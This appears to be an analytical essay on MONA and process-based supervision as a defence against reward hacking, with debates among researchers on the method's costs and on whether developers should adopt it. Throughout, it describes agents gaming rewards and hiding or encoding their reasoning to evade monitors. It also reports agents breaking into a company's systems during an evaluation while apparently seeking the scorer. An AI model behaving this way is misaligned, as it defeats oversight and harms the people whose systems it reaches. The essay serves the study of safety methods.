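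## What does an agent lose if its overseer must approve each step?

An agent that needs approval for each step loses the honest work it never learns to do because its overseer can't see the point of it. It will also score lower than a cheating agent on any measure that cheating can raise, but its developer loses nothing of value there. MONA removes an agent's incentive to learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it also keeps the agent from learning excellent strategies that people can't understand.

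In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines two companies, one that insists on process-based supervision and one that lets its staff build the most powerful system they can by any method. He expects the first company to fall far behind once AI systems are capable enough to transform the world, and suspects that its system might never do anything significant. But he thought process-based supervision might not hold back the systems of 2023, and might even help them, because they were so poor at working things out and learning from mistakes.

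### An agent with no stake in the project

The agent in Karnofsky's scheme learns only from how its next proposal would look in an audit, before anyone carries it out. Byrnes compares it to a worker who believes, with every email, that the world will end just before it goes out and that the boss will then judge the unsent draft. What the email would achieve matters only if the boss foresees it. Byrnes thinks it is misleading to picture this agent as a bored employee, because even a bored employee knows that people may reply to an email, that the boss will ask about it next week, and that a performance review is coming.

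The overseer therefore has to direct the project, but some useful steps make sense only to whoever has done the work so far. In Byrnes's example, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. The question may be vital or a waste of time, and the overseer would need to know a lot about the current design, aerospace engineering and metallurgy to tell which.

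The auditor must judge whether a question is useful as well as reasonable, because a thousand or a million similar questions might sound just as reasonable, and the agent has no reason of its own to prefer the useful one. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 would advance the design, and that the auditor approves it along with 1% of the useless ones. The auditor then approves about ten useless proposals for every useful one. If only one proposal in a million is useful, the number is about 10,000. To do much better, the auditor might have to repeat a large part of the project, which Byrnes doubts would be practical.

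*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) constructs an extreme case of shallow foresight. The paper is about agents that choose actions by scoring them a few steps ahead, not about training, but an overseer with limited foresight could make the same mistake. At each fork, the agent chooses between a good action and a decoy that scores slightly higher. Neither brings any reward for k steps, and on the next step only the good action does. An agent that looks k steps ahead sees no difference in reward, so it follows the score and takes the decoy every time. With a horizon of 101 steps and a lookahead of nine, it passes ten forks and earns nothing, while the best policy collects the reward ten times. This result depends on the score consistently favouring the decoy, since an overseer who chose at random would get about half the forks right.

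Gathering information is also difficult because the auditors can't easily tell whether the system needs it. Byrnes imagines a system that is developing cheaper lidar and says it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses. It proposes to buy the official American laser safety standard for $225. The system may be unsure, or it may already know the answer and have learned that cautious requests score well. The auditors can ask whether they would be unsure themselves, but that is a poor guide, because the system has the project's history, while the auditors have more time to think about this step and a lifetime of experience.

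Training can therefore teach an agent to request information that auditors think it might need, which may differ from what it needs. At $225 the mistake is cheap, but the same problem arises when an agent requests a month of laboratory tests. The problem could also slow down a coding agent looking for a fault, since much of that work is deciding which file to read or which value to print next.

Byrnes's remaining example is a move in the board game Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as move 37 of their second game. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

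They add that Go is a special case because its reward is perfectly specified, so a baffling strategy that keeps winning must be good. When the reward has flaws, a baffling strategy may be a real discovery, or it may have led to an unfamiliar situation where the reward is wrong, and people can't always tell which. MONA rules out both kinds of strategy, so it gives up some brilliant discoveries to avoid some disasters. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes.

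### How much could a better overseer recover?

Farquhar and colleagues note that approving a plan takes less skill than inventing one, so the aeroplane's overseer only has to recognise that a question about tempering is a good one, not come up with it. In their post about the work, they add that an agent might invent a new strategy and explain to people why it would work, or use familiar methods at a speed and scale that people can't match.

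An explanation could help considerably with the bolts, because the agent can give the overseer missing context. It would help less with the laser standard, because the agent's account of its own uncertainty may be false. It might not help at all with a move like AlphaGo's if the system had no reasons that a person could follow. Explanations also give the agent a chance to persuade the overseer.

Overseers could also take much longer over their judgements, even the thousands of hours that Farquhar and colleagues allow. They don't have to keep up with a working agent, because developers can collect their approval in advance and use it for training later. Byrnes grants that long audits with help from AI would reduce the disadvantage of giving up moves that nobody understands, but doesn't think they would eliminate it.

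People could not give every step this much attention. Spending one minute on each of the roughly 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero sampled during training would take a person about 88,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work. Long audits could cover only a small sample, and a learned overseer would have to generalise from them to everything else. It would need to be hard to fool and have enough foresight to recognise steps unlike those in the sample.

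### Can the agent surpass its overseer?

Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, MONA does at least as well as imitating an expert. Let π be the expert's policy, and v(s) the total reward the expert would expect to collect from situation s onwards. The approval for a step is the expected value of v in the situation that follows, written s′. In each situation, MONA then chooses the action a that maximises

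r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

Each option's value is its immediate reward plus what the expert could be expected to earn from there. The expert's own choice is among the options, so the best option can't be worse than that choice. Imitation would copy the expert's choice even if a better one were available.

Suppose a software engineer usually starts on a bug by reading the code, and fixes it 60% of the time. If someone first gave her a short program that reproduces the bug, she would fix it 70% of the time. She wouldn't have thought of writing that program, but she can see that it would help. An agent trained to imitate her would start by reading the code, while a MONA agent would write the program. The MONA agent could also improve on her choices at every later step, so it could end up performing much better than she does.

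The theorem assumes that approval accurately forecasts the expert's results. In the theorem, a step's value also depends on what the expert could do next, so approval can rule out moves that require greater skill to follow up. Suppose a human player taking over would win 50% of the time after a conventional move but only 45% after AlphaGo's, because they wouldn't know how to continue. AlphaGo might win 55% of the time after the conventional move and 60% after its own. Approval based on the human's prospects would favour the conventional move. An overseer who estimated AlphaGo's prospects instead could approve the better move, but would need good reason to believe that the program could follow it up well.

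Some experimental evidence suggests that an agent can improve beyond its overseer. A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues asked whether letting the overseer model choose each action would work just as well. A MONA agent might learn only to copy the overseer's choices, or it might learn to make impressive but useless ones. Ideally, it would find useful actions that the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

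A co-author of the paper replied that the results looked like this last possibility, because real performance rose during training in both language-model tasks. That rise is weaker evidence than it seems. In the coding task, the researchers had told the agent to program badly but hadn't handicapped the overseer. Some of the feedback in both tasks also came from automatic checks, such as whether the loan decision was correct. The co-author relied on existing results and didn't report a direct comparison with an overseer that chose the actions itself.

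Another commenter suggested that the loss depends on how hard it is to recognise a good idea compared with producing one. If good ideas are obvious once somebody proposes them, MONA might perform as well as the best ordinary training. If recognising them is even harder than producing them, the agent's suggestions are worthless and the overseer is effectively working alone. Byrnes's examples are mostly ones where good ideas are hard to recognise, while people replying to him assume something closer to the opposite. Real projects contain both kinds of idea, so the loss will probably vary a great deal between tasks.

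Byrnes's warning about language models also applies to this argument, and he worries that there are good answers to his objections that he hasn't thought of. One possible answer is that a language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing before anyone approves its steps, so it already tends to propose things that would advance a project. Its overseer may only have to choose between a few sensible options rather than find one useful proposal in a million. This advantage is likely to shrink if developers want agents to discover strategies that aren't in that writing.

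### When results come too late

In 2022, Ought argued the opposite, that process-based systems would be more capable than outcome-based ones at some of the most important tasks. Its examples include forecasts over years or decades, government policy, personal and institutional planning, and AI alignment research. In these fields, data on results are expensive or even impossible to collect. A developer who wants to train a system on the long-term consequences of vaccines can't wait decades to find out whether each attempt was right.

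Results arrive much faster when a system tries to keep people watching videos, persuade them in a short conversation or design a toxic molecule. Outcome training therefore improves these abilities first. Ought worried that AI would get better at persuasion and weapons before it got any better at helping people decide what to do about them. If developers could break a long task into short ones that people can judge, they could train systems for slow tasks too.

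We can learn little about such tasks from the comparisons in mathematics, where an answer key gives a result immediately. But the case for an advantage is theoretical, and process-based supervision might be the better method only because there is no alternative. If experts are bad at forecasting 20 years ahead, they will approve bad forecasting steps, and nobody will find out for 20 years. Outcome training may also have more to offer than Ought allows. A developer could train a system to forecast past events it hadn't already read about, and hope that the skill carried over to future events.

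Ivan Vendrov, commenting on Ought's essay, doubted that process-based systems would remain easier to understand and make safe as they grew more complex. He thought he could probably predict the failures of a machine learning system better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code, if he knew what outcome and environment the system had been optimised for. Either might fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs, but such inputs are probably easier to generate automatically for the machine learning system, which makes it easier to protect. He therefore thought it plausible that developers should use their limited human supervision to specify the outcome better.

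This is a strong objection to systems built from many parts. A reviewer might understand each of 100 parts perfectly and still miss a harmful interaction among the 4,950 pairs. The objection has less force against MONA, which can train a single undivided network, although rating its steps still takes human attention. Vendrov's alternative also requires an outcome that developers can specify and observe, which suits a program with good tests much better than a 20-year policy. And an agent working on the open internet won't stay in its training environment.

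### Why developers have held back

When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in January 2025, they advised against using it on current systems. They thought that agents were still too weak and were used in relatively low-stakes ways, and that developers could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They therefore recommended better monitoring first. They expected MONA to become necessary, though not sufficient, once important hacks would go undetected or be hard to correct. Models that seemed capable of copying themselves would be a warning sign.

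They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They argue that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor can't detect.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked in the discussion of the post why companies hadn't already adopted MONA if it worked. He thought it looked like a very scalable way to train an agent to use a computer. Shah was reluctant to speculate publicly because he works for such a company. But he said he could suggest improvements to the efficiency of any leading laboratory, so the lack of adoption is not strong evidence that the method fails. He added that MONA would often reduce the recorded reward and that there wasn't much serious reward hacking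 at the time, so a developer would have given up reward for little benefit.

In February 2025, Shah and the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger debated whether developers would switch to MONA without prompting once this changed. Roger thought they would. He argued that if training on long-term results caused visible problems, researchers trying to improve their products would obviously shorten the horizon, and that experiments on toy tasks would not affect that decision.

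Shah replied that the cause of the problems might not be obvious. He imagined a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because this makes its programs faster. The programs fail in use, and the developers conclude that nobody can anticipate everything. If they had also trained an agent with MONA, they might have noticed that its code caused fewer faults, but they would have had no particular reason to try. Roger agreed that this was at least plausible. Developers might correct one failure after another without realising that the failures had a common cause, because no single failure would seem to justify switching methods.

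They also disagreed about priorities. Roger guessed that the AI systems companies use to speed up safety research won't usually have invisible long-term hacking problems. He would rather accept a loss of performance for other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. He said he would change his mind if MONA reduced performance very little, or if there were decent evidence that it solved invisible hacking with catastrophic consequences. Shah answered doubts like this by saying that nobody knew how much performance would be lost. He thought developers could use MONA in production almost immediately, because the training had been about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning. The unsolved problem was how to provide approval that makes an agent perform well, and he didn't think anyone had tried to solve it.

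For this reason, Shah thought it would be a mistake to wait. He expected a developer's first attempt at MONA to go badly, and a developer who had practised giving approval to do much better. Three years earlier, Ought had similarly predicted that if early advanced AI caused trouble, people would switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, but only if the necessary skills already existed.

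Ought also explained why those skills might not develop. A team can build a system from parts that each have a clear purpose, then tune the whole system to improve one overall score until the parts no longer make sense separately. Ought thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on results than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers' tastes favoured outcome-based methods even where these worked worse. It hoped that impressive results or new laws might encourage process-based methods instead.

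### Does the advice still hold for the agents of 2026?

Shah's remark that there was little serious reward hacking is out of date. The case for doing without MONA now depends on correcting hacks as they appear, which Farquhar and colleagues call "patching". They say that for patching to work, overseers must notice that something is wrong, and developers must be able to fix the problem without breaking the agent and then replace the agent, all before serious damage occurs.

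The Qwen Team's work suggests that the first two conditions still hold fairly well for coding agents. Its precautions almost eliminated hacked solutions, and the share of clean solutions rose. But Xiaomi's MiMo team found many loopholes that its existing procedures had missed. Developers can still stop and replace an agent during training, though this would be harder with one that runs a complicated service around the clock.

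The attack on Hugging Face casts the most doubt on the last condition, because the agents reached a real company's systems before anyone stopped them. It also shows that agents no longer work only in low-stakes settings. But the attack happened during an evaluation, so MONA could have helped only by changing what the agents had learned beforehand. METR found that the agents seemed to be after information about the scorer, which is consistent with a habit learned from outcome rewards but doesn't establish it. The attack is a good reason to test MONA on capable agents, but it isn't yet evidence that MONA would have prevented the attack.

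No developer seems to have publicly reported training agents with MONA's combination of foresight approval and myopic optimisation. The lack of reports is weak evidence about what companies do, because they disclose little about how they reward their strongest models. Most methods that companies and academic researchers describe use feedback on steps to make outcome training more efficient.

Microsoft's *Agent Lightning*, a tool for training existing agents, is structured much like MONA but lacks its main protection. After a task ends, the tool estimates how much each of the agent's calls to a language model contributed to the outcome and rewards each call separately. Training can then treat every call as a one-step problem, as MONA does. But the rewards are based on the observed outcome, so a call that helped to rig the result could be rewarded for it. Engineers at Microsoft (2026), describing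 problems with training agents at production scale, were concerned that a batch of attempts may vary too little in outcome to teach the agent anything, even while the average reward keeps rising.

Academic work has the same emphasis. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a single reward at the end of a long task can't show which actions mattered. It estimates the value of each step in hindsight, whereas an overseer who must approve each step judges it in advance. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews several other ways to reward individual steps. One of them, TRACE, calculates a reward for each turn from the probability that a frozen model assigns to the known right answer.

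Some methods do judge the steps themselves. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one called ARCO, which scores each step of an agent's work against written criteria and updates the criteria as the agent changes. Another, ARBOR, scores search agents against reusable criteria and adds those scores to their basic reward, so that training can continue when several attempts have equally good outcomes. A developer with such a system already has much of what MONA needs, but would still have to turn the judge's scores into foresight approval and make the training myopic.

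Shah hoped in 2025 that others would test MONA on more realistic tasks, because most of his team had moved on to other work. Heath's small reproduction suggests that building a useful overseer will be harder than changing the training code. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, warn against using full-horizon reinforcement learning with any reward that acts as a monitor, unless the developer will tolerate an agent that encodes its reasoning to evade the monitor. Even developers who don't want to adopt MONA have reason to follow this advice now.
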